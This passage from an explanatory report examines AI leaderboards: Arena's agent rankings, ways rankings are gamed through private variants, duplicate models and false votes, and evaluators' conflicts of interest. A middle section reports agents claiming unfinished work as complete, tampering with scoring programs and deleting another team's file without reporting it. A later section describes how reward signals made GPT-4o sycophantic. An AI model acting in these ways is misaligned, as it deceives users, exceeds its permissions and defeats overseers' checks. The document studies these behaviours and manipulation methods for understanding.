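For each signal, Arena then calculated:

net improvement of A = average result with A − average result across all models

A model's net improvement is its result minus the average across models, in which every model usually counts equally. If three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, the average is 60% and their net improvements are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Arena corrected for how often it had assigned each model, gave recent sessions more weight and averaged the five signals. By 13 August 2026, it had recorded 1,793,983 sessions on 49 models, and Claude Opus 5 led with a net improvement of 12.19% (Arena, 2026).

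The main strength of this design is random assignment, which should give every model a similar mix of people and tasks. If users picked their own agents, people with difficult projects might choose the most expensive one and make it look worse than it is. Sessions also capture work that few people would bring to a voting site. In one week, users gave agents 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% were research and 9.1% were creating documents.

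However, the random draw doesn't fully prevent bias in signals that exist only after something has gone wrong. Suppose that in 100 sessions agent A makes 10 mistakes and fixes 6 when corrected, while agent B makes 40 and fixes 32. B's steerability is 80% and A's is 60%, yet B leaves eight mistakes unfixed and A leaves four. Command recovery has the same problem, because an agent that rarely fails may fail only on the hardest commands. The signals based on clicks and messages also depend on which users respond.

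Net improvement also depends on which other models are in the ranking. When stronger models join, the average rises and every older model's figure falls, even if the model performs as well as before. On 18 November Arena revised the signals and replaced the percentages with an index.

As of 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models using 1,064,228 sessions. It combines task completion, users' praise or complaints, steerability and how reliably models handle commands. The table shows some of the leading models, with their median costs and times.

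| Rank | Model | Index | Task completion | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 | – |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,327 | 1,303 | $4.55 | 13 minutes |
| 7 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 | 17 minutes |

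Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon were in the reverse order in that week's text ranking. Fable's settings differed between the rankings, but the contrast is still a strong reason not to choose a coding agent by its text rank.

Fable leads the index by 107 points but is 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion alone, so most of its lead must come from the other signals. Sonnet also costs a quarter as much, so someone who mainly wants the job finished should probably try it first. Steerability matters more for users who expect to correct the agent often.

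### Two ways to measure misconduct

While studying these sessions, Arena noticed that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete. Approval clicks are bad at detecting this, because the user may believe the agent. On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. It counts three kinds of failure:

- unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without permission
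- false attribution, where the agent credits a statement or fact to the wrong source
- deceptive completion, where the agent claims to have finished work, or made checks, when it hasn't.

Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the first table, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, scored 82.7, and Arena named it among the highest-scoring models.

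Two months later, the same model did very badly on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test by the security company Gray Swan that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%.

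Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

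The two results can both be right, because Gray Swan chose situations in which an agent could cheat, whereas Arena used whatever its users asked for. Suppose only 2% of ordinary sessions offer a tempting shortcut, and an agent takes half of those shortcuts. It would misbehave in 1% of ordinary sessions and look trustworthy, but it would fail about half the time in a test where every task offered one.

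The definitions also overlap only partly. Deleting another team's file would probably count as misconduct under both, but Gray Swan's test doesn't focus on false attribution, and most of Arena's users don't give agents a scoring program to tamper with. Detection may also differ, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios and knows what a proper solution looks like, while cheating in an ordinary session can leave a record that looks like success.

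Arena reasonably argues for using real sessions because fixed tests stop working once models recognise them. But a model that recognised Gray Swan's test would presumably behave better on it, so recognition doesn't easily explain why Grok did so much worse there.

Arena's index better indicates how often a typical user of its agents will run into a problem, provided it detects most failures. Gray Swan's test is more informative for a company that plans to let an agent work unsupervised on shared systems, where it may have more opportunities to cheat and deleting a single file can set another team back by days.

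## How rankings can be gamed

A company can raise a model's rank on Arena by testing many versions and publishing only the one that scores highest, or by training it to give answers that Arena's voters like. Arena allows both practices within limits. Anyone can also try to change a model's rank by casting false votes, which Arena tries to block.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Every score includes some luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose a company tests ten equally good private variants (unreleased models under code names). Some will score too high and some too low. These errors cancel out on average, but the company publishes the variant with the highest score, and that score is probably too high.

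How much this inflates the score depends on the standard error, the typical size of the luck in one score. It is about half the margin that Arena prints after "±". If the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the best of ten scores will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. With 3,000 votes the margin is roughly ±12 points and the standard error about 6, which gives these figures:

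| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 14 |

Nine points is more than the gap between first and second place in late November 2026.

New votes correct this error because the chosen variant is no more likely than any other to be lucky in them. If Arena keeps the private votes in the calculation, a 9-point excess falls to about 4.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to less than 1 point after 27,000. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the excess disappears if the ranking uses only votes cast after release.

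Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the top-scoring one remains after new votes come in. A company that finds the version Arena's visitors like best has learned something about what those visitors prefer, but its other customers may have different preferences.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone can download, and advertised a second-place ranking on Arena. That ranking belonged to a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

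Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what Arena expected from developers. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review and promised to change its policy.

A drop of 30 places is too large to be luck. The experimental version was also among the models that fell when Arena's researchers adjusted scores for tone and emoji, so its style had probably won it votes. Anyone who downloaded Maverick because it ranked second would have got a different model, which voters liked much less.

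### Private tests, uneven draws and removals

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported how widely companies tested private variants. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. The study combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" used about 5,800 battles collected from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 to find private variants of models. It counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the ranking for questions about images. Google had 10, the small company Reka had one, and university labs had none.

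Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. Publishing the better of two such copies would add about 6 points on average. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so some of it was probably real.

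Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's highest daily figure was 3.3%. Extra battles don't directly raise a model's score, but they narrow its margin of error and give the company more prompts to learn from. By the study's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%.

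Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model's results come from older prompts, which can distort the ranking if people now ask for different things. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task. Withdrawing one model as the mix of tasks changed reordered the ranking. They invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that removals can cause this problem but not how large it is on Arena.

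### Training towards the votes

A developer can use Arena's past prompts to prepare for future ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. Companies that run their own models get every prompt those models receive on Arena, while others could request only 20% of the data. Testing more variants also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

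To see how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and had GPT-4o choose between that version's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU's exam questions |
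|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the training improved the model's performance on Arena but not in general. The table supports the first claim better than the second, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a model could become much better at conversation without gaining knowledge. People's votes on prompts from a different site would have been a better test of whether the improvement carried over.

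### Arena's reply

Arena disputed six of the claims and said it was working with the researchers to amend the paper. The last column shows what the paper says now.

| Claim | Arena's reply | The paper now |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models make up 8.8% of the data | Counting open-weight models too, the figure is 40.9% | Gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones |
| Private testing can add 100 points | It adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes remove them | Gives 50 points for 20 variants in the text, but still 100 for 10 in a summary |
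| Identical copies got notably different scores | The confidence intervals overlap | Keeps the claim and prints the intervals |
| Large companies get preferential treatment | Any developer can test variants if Arena has capacity | Keeps the claim |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | It had been public since March 2024 | Keeps the claim |
| Arena data improved performance by 112% | The test used ArenaHard and an AI judge, not Arena's voters | Keeps the figure and names ArenaHard |

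The researchers largely conceded the first point. Their two figures for open models now add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's own.

Arena is also right that luck adds far less than 100 points. Its estimate of 11 points is close to the 14 in the table of equally good variants above. The larger figures depend on how much Singh and colleagues chose to make the simulated variants differ. An 11-point gain can still decide which model ranks first. Arena first responded on social media that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that this did not address the problem of companies choosing which model to release after seeing the scores.

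On preferential treatment, Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested private variants before the study. They don't show that Arena turned anyone away, but even if private testing was open to everyone, it was of little use to developers who didn't know about it. Arena also promised to state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which suggests its published policy had not made this clear.

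The 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. Singh and colleagues defend ArenaHard by citing its results' 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. That correlation is based on ordinary models and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena's prompts.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 with its main claims intact, but its abstract no longer named Meta, Google or OpenAI.

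### The rules now in force

Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena labelled a score "provisional" only if the model's developer had tested more than ten variants at once, and it removed the label after 2,000 new votes. Under the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena labels the score of any model it tested anonymously "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes. The current rule covers more models but sets no specific number of votes.

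Companies can still test as many variants as Arena has room for, see the results privately and withdraw any variant. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and to publish every result. Arena did neither, though it now keeps a public list of retired models.

Arena's rules on early releases would cover a case like Maverick's. A company that wants a ranking before its public launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also release the model within two weeks, and Arena removes the score if the two versions differ. Enforcement depends on someone noticing the difference, which is harder when a model runs only on the company's own servers.

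LMArena said it would share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, but by April 2026 it was promising only "a fraction" of its data. Outsiders may therefore be less able to check the ranking than the 2025 policy would have allowed.

### Copies on the public ranking

A company can publicly release several nearly identical models and advertise whichever ranks highest, even if the leaderboard waits for new votes. Hays and colleagues simulated this by treating Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality, adding copies and generating new votes. Adding just one copy raised some models' best placing by seven or more ranks. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes, such as coding and expert prompts.

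One proposal is to have companies rank their own models in advance. Arena would then lower a model's score whenever it exceeded that of a model the company had ranked above it. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 higher, but copy 1 scores 1490 and copy 2 scores 1510. Arena would lower copy 2's score to 1490, so the company would gain nothing from the second copy. Because companies can misjudge their own models, a milder version applies the rule only when the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

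Copies of one model can also change how other models rank. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leaderboard Hacking* on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they added ten copies of whichever competitor would help it most. The model typically rose one to seven places, and the largest gain was 15. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain to eight places, but the average gain rose from 2.7 places to 2.8.

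### How many false votes it takes

Hiding models' names offers limited protection against false votes, because models have recognisable habits. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with help from Arena's developers, reports that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time. The researchers then simulated an attack offline by adding false votes to 1.7 million real ones. A real attacker would have to open many battles for each false vote, because the chosen model rarely comes up.

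| Change in rank | False votes | Battles opened |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can raise a chosen model's rank even through battles that don't involve it. All the scores are calculated together, so a vote against a close rival can help. In simulations with 20,000 battles, rigging votes only in the chosen model's battles raised it by four places on average, while rigging votes in every battle raised it by about ten. The models started at about 92nd place on average, where many scores are close together.

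Fleisig and colleagues moved some models up by as many as 20 places by adding up to 10,000 false votes to their smaller dataset. Raising a model two or three places took less than 2% of the total votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed which model ranked first in a set of 57,477 votes by adding nine, but they could choose which models were compared, and Arena's visitors can't.

The number of false votes needed to change a ranking grows roughly in line with the size of the dataset, according to Fleisig and colleagues. At two per cent of the 9.2 million votes behind the November 2026 text ranking, that would be about 184,000 false votes. This figure makes the ranking look safer than it is for new models, which have few votes of their own. For example, about 90 false votes against that month's leader could have erased its lead.

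An attacker may not need dishonest votes to raise a model's rank. Fleisig and colleagues added battles in whichever language most favoured each model, keeping the real voters' choices. Extra battles in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Combining extra prompts with copies of other models raised a model by as many as 45 places. Every vote could be sincere, so a search for abnormal voters might find nothing. The researchers suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, but Arena would then have to decide how much weight a language such as Hungarian should get.

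All these results come from simulations. In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking in this way.

### How well the defences work

In 2024 Chiang and colleagues tested a method that flags people whose votes differ too much from past votes on the same models. They tried it on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. A strict setting caught 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. A looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight ordinary users. The abnormal users weren't trying to hide, so a careful attacker would probably be harder to catch.

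*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* used simulations to test a way of detecting attackers. It caught those who voted at random when their chosen model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. Arena could catch more of the attackers who follow the ranking by publishing slightly altered scores, but this would make the table less accurate for everyone else.

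Min and colleagues measured three defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Suspending anyone who makes the same choice 100 times in a row | Removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack |
| Testing for abnormal voting patterns | Caught only about 20% of attackers who made a fifth of their votes look normal, and who kept over 85% of their gain |
| Discarding votes against a model with more than a 70% expected chance of winning | Cut the gain from about ten places to six or seven |

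The last defence would also distort the ranking. A model with a 75% chance of winning should lose a quarter of its battles, and throwing out all those losses would make it appear to win every time.

Making attacks expensive seems more promising than identifying attackers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that attacking a leaderboard with no defences would cost about $440. If Arena refused to count repeated prompts, each battle would cost the attacker around $2.20, so the 45,000 battles needed to move from second place to first would cost about $99,000. A company that can easily recognise its own model would pay less.

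In May 2025, LMArena listed its protections, which included automatic bot checks on every chat and vote, a daily limit on votes from each network address, and a delay before publishing the ranking so that staff could deal with problems. The list gives no figures for how many false votes these measures stop. Compulsory accounts would make false votes harder to cast, but might drive away people who came for a quick answer.

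### Betting on the ranking

Betting markets give people with no connection to an AI company a reason to manipulate Arena. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people can bet on which model or company will lead at a set time. DeFi Rate, a trade site, reports that both have markets that settle on Arena's text ranking, without style control, on 31 December 2026. If companies tie on rank, Polymarket compares their scores, including decimals that Arena doesn't display, so a fraction of a point could decide which bets pay out.

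The sums traded on which company has the best AI model have become large enough to matter. In October 2025, 1,636 people traded about $240,000 on whether xAI would have the top model, according to Struct's *will xai have the best ai model on october 31*. Struct's *will meta have a 1 ai model this year* reports that by June 2026, trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month had reached $1.81 million.

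An attacker's possible winnings depend on the contracts they hold, not on the total amount traded. Somebody who bought 10,000 contracts at 20 cents each would pay $2,000 and receive $10,000 if the bet came in, a profit of $8,000. That would cover an attack costing $440 but not one costing $99,000, and buying many more contracts would push up the price. Bettors therefore have a motive to manipulate the rankings if false votes are cheap, but these trading figures are no evidence that anyone has done so.

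### What SEAL's secrecy protects

The expert-judged SEAL leaderboards of 2024 were much harder to game in these ways. Hiring judges ruled out votes by strangers, and keeping the prompts secret made it hard to train for the test. SEAL also excluded developers that had already encountered the prompts, which kept companies from submitting variants until one scored well by chance. With SEAL's margins of error of around ±30 points, publishing the best of ten equally good variants would have raised a company's score by more than 20 points.

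Because SEAL's data was private, outsiders had to trust Scale AI. They couldn't check whether the prompts were fair, whether they favoured one company's style or whether the experts had judged the answers correctly. Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its votes, which has allowed researchers to find many of the weaknesses described here. Outsiders could have missed similar faults in SEAL's data.

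Showdown has less of this protection because users write the prompts and cast the votes. But they need an account on Scale AI's chat tool, which should make it harder for one person to pose as thousands of voters.

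## What the leaderboards do to AI development

A company that trains a model to win more votes on Arena may make it more useful to everyone, or only better at pleasing the site's visitors. The outcome depends on how well people's votes match what helps them later, and on how closely developers follow the votes.

### How rankings could speed up progress

Arena gives developers a target that doesn't saturate the way static benchmarks do. A model has to beat its current rivals on new prompts, so a better answer always has some value. For example, if two models both solve a school mathematics problem, the one that explains it more clearly can still win.

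Hiding the names also helps little-known developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had prototypes on the site months before its R1 model made it famous in the West in early 2025.

Developers can also see how users react to a model before releasing it. LMArena (2025) says it had run more than 300 such tests by April 2025. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the code name "summit", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

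The best-known test involved an image model that Google had already named Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Google's *How Nano Banana got its name* recounts that in late July 2025 the team was preparing for launch but still needed a code name for the model on LMArena. LMArena's *Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image)* credits the model with more than 5 million votes, compared with about 3 million for the whole site in its first two years. Google released the model in late August, so it had time to fix a fault or pick between versions during the test, but not much time to train a new model.

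Published votes and prompts help people outside the large companies too. By April 2025 the site had released 1.5 million prompts for research. The releases haven't kept up with the site's growth. LMArena, by its own count, released 145,000 battles as open data between May 2025 and early January 2026, or about 3 for every 1,000 votes cast.

### What labs do with the results

Platforms and their investors often say that votes improve AI, and they profit if people believe it. In LMArena's announcement of its first funding, an investor from Lightspeed Venture Partners called the votes indispensable to how leading labs improve their products. When LMArena launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025, it said that labs used its feedback to build more reliable models.

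The labs' own behaviour is better evidence that leaderboards influence development. Google describes Chatbot Arena as a powerful testing ground. Meta went much further and customised a private version of Llama 4 Maverick for human voters. Labs also spend millions of dollars on evaluations, which they would be unlikely to do if they ignored the results.

Some of that money may buy publicity, though. According to the investment research firm Sacra, labs pay Design Arena, a younger rival, to benchmark models on launch day, as well as to provide preference data and diagnose a model's weaknesses.

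Votes are also only one of many influences on training. Lambert, who helped train the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, estimates in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that labs prioritize raising their scores on about 50 tests. They keep human comparisons for qualities those tests can't measure. Lambert also argues that popular benchmarks reflect how companies were training models at the time. Arena partly fits this description, since it began ranking agents in June 2026, after companies had been building them for some time.

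Anthropic's recent models are good evidence that not every lab guides its development by Arena's text ranking. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 did no better there than the older Claude Opus 4.6, even though Fable led on tests. A company that mainly wanted a high text score would probably have made different choices. LMArena said in June 2025 that developers differ in how they use and value human preferences.

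### From votes to answers that please

Developers can use votes to train a chatbot. They collect pairs of answers marked with which one people preferred, then train a second program, called a reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. This step often uses the same Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses for its ranking. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

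The chatbot learns whatever the reward model scores highly, including things that voters liked for poor reasons, such as citations that don't support a claim. Training can also turn a slight preference into a constant habit. If voters choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time, flattery earns a lead of 35 points on a leaderboard. But a chatbot that always gives the answer with the higher predicted score will flatter every time, unless something else in its training prevents it. People then vote on the new version, and those votes can help train the next one.

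Arena supplies some of the data for this loop. Under LMSYS's March 2024 policy, developers who tested an unreleased model could receive samples of up to 20% of the votes. Arena still shares conversations from these tests and says it does so to help developers improve their models. Singh and colleagues showed that training on such data can work, at least for a small model, but they did not show how much the large labs do it.

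### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest example of feedback producing flattery is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

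OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

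A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a tenant says they plan to stop paying rent until the landlord fixes the boiler. A candid answer warns that they could face eviction, while a flattering one praises them for standing up for themselves. The scores here are invented:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 8 | 6 |
| Expected user feedback | 4 | 9 |
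| Total if feedback counts for 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Total if feedback counts for 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

Neither answer has changed between the last two rows, but training would now favour the flattering one.

OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. Its automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

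By Sunday 27 April OpenAI clearly saw the problem, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when users' reactions looked good.

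In OpenAI's account, the new training signal and the favourable test results both came from people using ChatGPT, and Arena votes played no part. The case is still relevant to Arena because OpenAI's trials with small groups of users can include side-by-side choices much like Arena's battles, and people can like an answer at first but be worse off for having followed it.

Arena's voters may be better or worse than ChatGPT's users at spotting flattery. They compare two answers, and flattery is probably easier to notice next to a candid answer. ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button have usually seen only one answer. But most Arena conversations are very short, and people vote before they have acted on the advice. OpenAI can at least see whether people keep using a model over the following weeks.

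Separate tests can find some of what votes miss. In March 2026 Arena published results from BullshitBench, which asks models questions based on nonsense. The more than 80 models tested clearly objected to anywhere from 2% to 91% of the questions. A visitor who believed the nonsense might well vote for a model that answered as if it made sense.

### What a high score predicts

Among the leading models, Arena scores are only loosely related to test results, as the votes from 2024 and 2025 already showed. The scores for 16–22 November 2026 show why a single correlation can mislead. Across Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the correlation between Artificial Analysis's index and Arena's text score was about 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without Kimi, which scored lowest on both, it falls to −0.95, because Arena's voters ranked the other three in the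 reverse of the index's order. Four models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but including weaker models also raises the correlation in larger tables. Most sensible measures rank strong models above weak ones, so a table with hundreds of old and new models can show a high correlation even if the two measures disagree about the top ten.

Votes on web development matched the tests better. Three of these models had scores in both, and they came in the same order, although Arena's gap between the first two was within the margin of error.

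The link with market share is probably even weaker. Arena's voters don't see a model's name or price before they vote, but customers do before they buy, and many people use whatever their employer provides. The leading models' Arena scores are so close that a small difference in price or convenience could easily outweigh a higher score.

Lambert gives an example from February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week. Their headline benchmark scores were almost equal, but he argues that they differed in how easy they were to use, how well they fitted into products and how they behaved on long tasks. People voting on a single chat answer see little of these differences.

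Even a strong link between scores and sales would be hard to interpret. A company that ranks first on Arena can advertise its rank and gain customers, so the ranking can help cause the sales it appears to predict.

### Who pays the referee

When the founders set up the company in April 2025, LMArena promised that its leaderboard would never be biased towards or against any provider. The founders said they hadn't fully worked out a business model. Five months later they launched AI Evaluations, which sells detailed reports, delivered by agreed dates, on how people respond to a model. Its customers include labs whose models appear in the public ranking.

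The figures in the table come from LMArena (2026), from its chief executive, Angelopoulos, and from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), a report by the financial news site HedgeCo.

| | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | – | about $0.6 billion |
| January 2026 | over $30 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | over $100 million | – |
| October 2026 | over $100 million | $3.1 billion |

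Arena's annualised revenue of $100 million is an estimate of a year's income based on its current rate of about $8.3 million a month. Customers pay for what they use, and the chief executive acknowledges that the income isn't recurring, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. An unhappy large customer could therefore cut its spending quickly, which gives it some leverage. In January 2026 LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that used its evaluations, but didn't say how much any of them paid.

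Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict, because they take fees from the companies whose debt they grade. The venture capital firm a16z, which invested in Arena, lists staying neutral among Arena's substantial challenges. The founders answer that their business depends on trust. This is a good reason not to falsify votes, since a scandal could destroy the value of everything Arena sells, but it is less reassuring about small choices that nobody would notice.

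Arena has to make many choices about its method, such as which votes to filter out and how strongly to adjust for style. When the top scores are nearly tied, a defensible change of method could decide which company leads. Arena could therefore favour a customer without breaking its own rules, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

Paying customers can gain an advantage even if the scoring is completely neutral. They get detailed analysis of where their models lose votes and samples of the feedback, and can use both to prepare the next version. LMArena promises flexible prices for open-weight developers and nonprofits, which should narrow the gap if the discounts are large enough.

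Competition doesn't remove the conflict, because rivals depend on the same customers. Design Arena opened in July 2025 with eight models. A year later its annualised revenue was about $60 million by Sacra's estimate, most of it from a few large customers.

Scale AI has a different conflict of interest, because it sells training data to AI labs and also ranks their models. Meta, whose Llama models Scale has ranked, has owned part of the company since June 2025. Scale could accidentally give a customer an advantage if, for instance, the same experts wrote both its training data and its secret test questions.

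### What outsiders can check

Arena's rules and promises cover several of these worries, but outsiders can verify only some of them.

| Arena's rule or promise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| It scores every public model by the same method, regardless of commercial interests | The ranking software, but not most of the votes |
| Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the result | Whether a model is missing from the table, but not always why |
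| At least 20% of battles are between public models only | Very little without complete records of battles |
| Paying customers can audit their results using samples of the feedback | Nothing, unless a customer publishes its sample |

The second rule is probably the most useful, because it stops a company from paying for a test and then hiding a bad result for a model that is already on sale. It doesn't apply to unreleased models, which companies can still withdraw. The third rule allows unreleased models to appear in up to 80% of battles, so visitors can end up spending much of their effort on private testing.

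Arena has also changed its policy on the hidden instructions that models receive on its site. The April 2026 policy let developers choose these instructions for their public models. The newer version, which also covers agents, leaves out that permission. If developers can still do this, a company could make its model friendlier on Arena without retraining it, and people using the model elsewhere might get a different style of answer.

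The most detailed outside investigation so far, by Singh and colleagues, relied partly on data that Cohere had received as a competitor on the site. University researchers don't usually have such data. In February 2026 Arena began to fund independent research on AI evaluation. This should produce more studies, but researchers who depend on Arena's money may be reluctant to criticise it. Releasing more of the votes would help researchers who aren't funded by Arena.

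Scale AI's published safeguards, such as keeping its 2024 prompts secret, deal mainly with leaks to developers. Outsiders can't check whether the people who sell training data have any contact with the people who write the tests. The results show no obvious favouritism towards Meta, since OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat came first when Scale AI launched Showdown, three months after Meta invested in the company.
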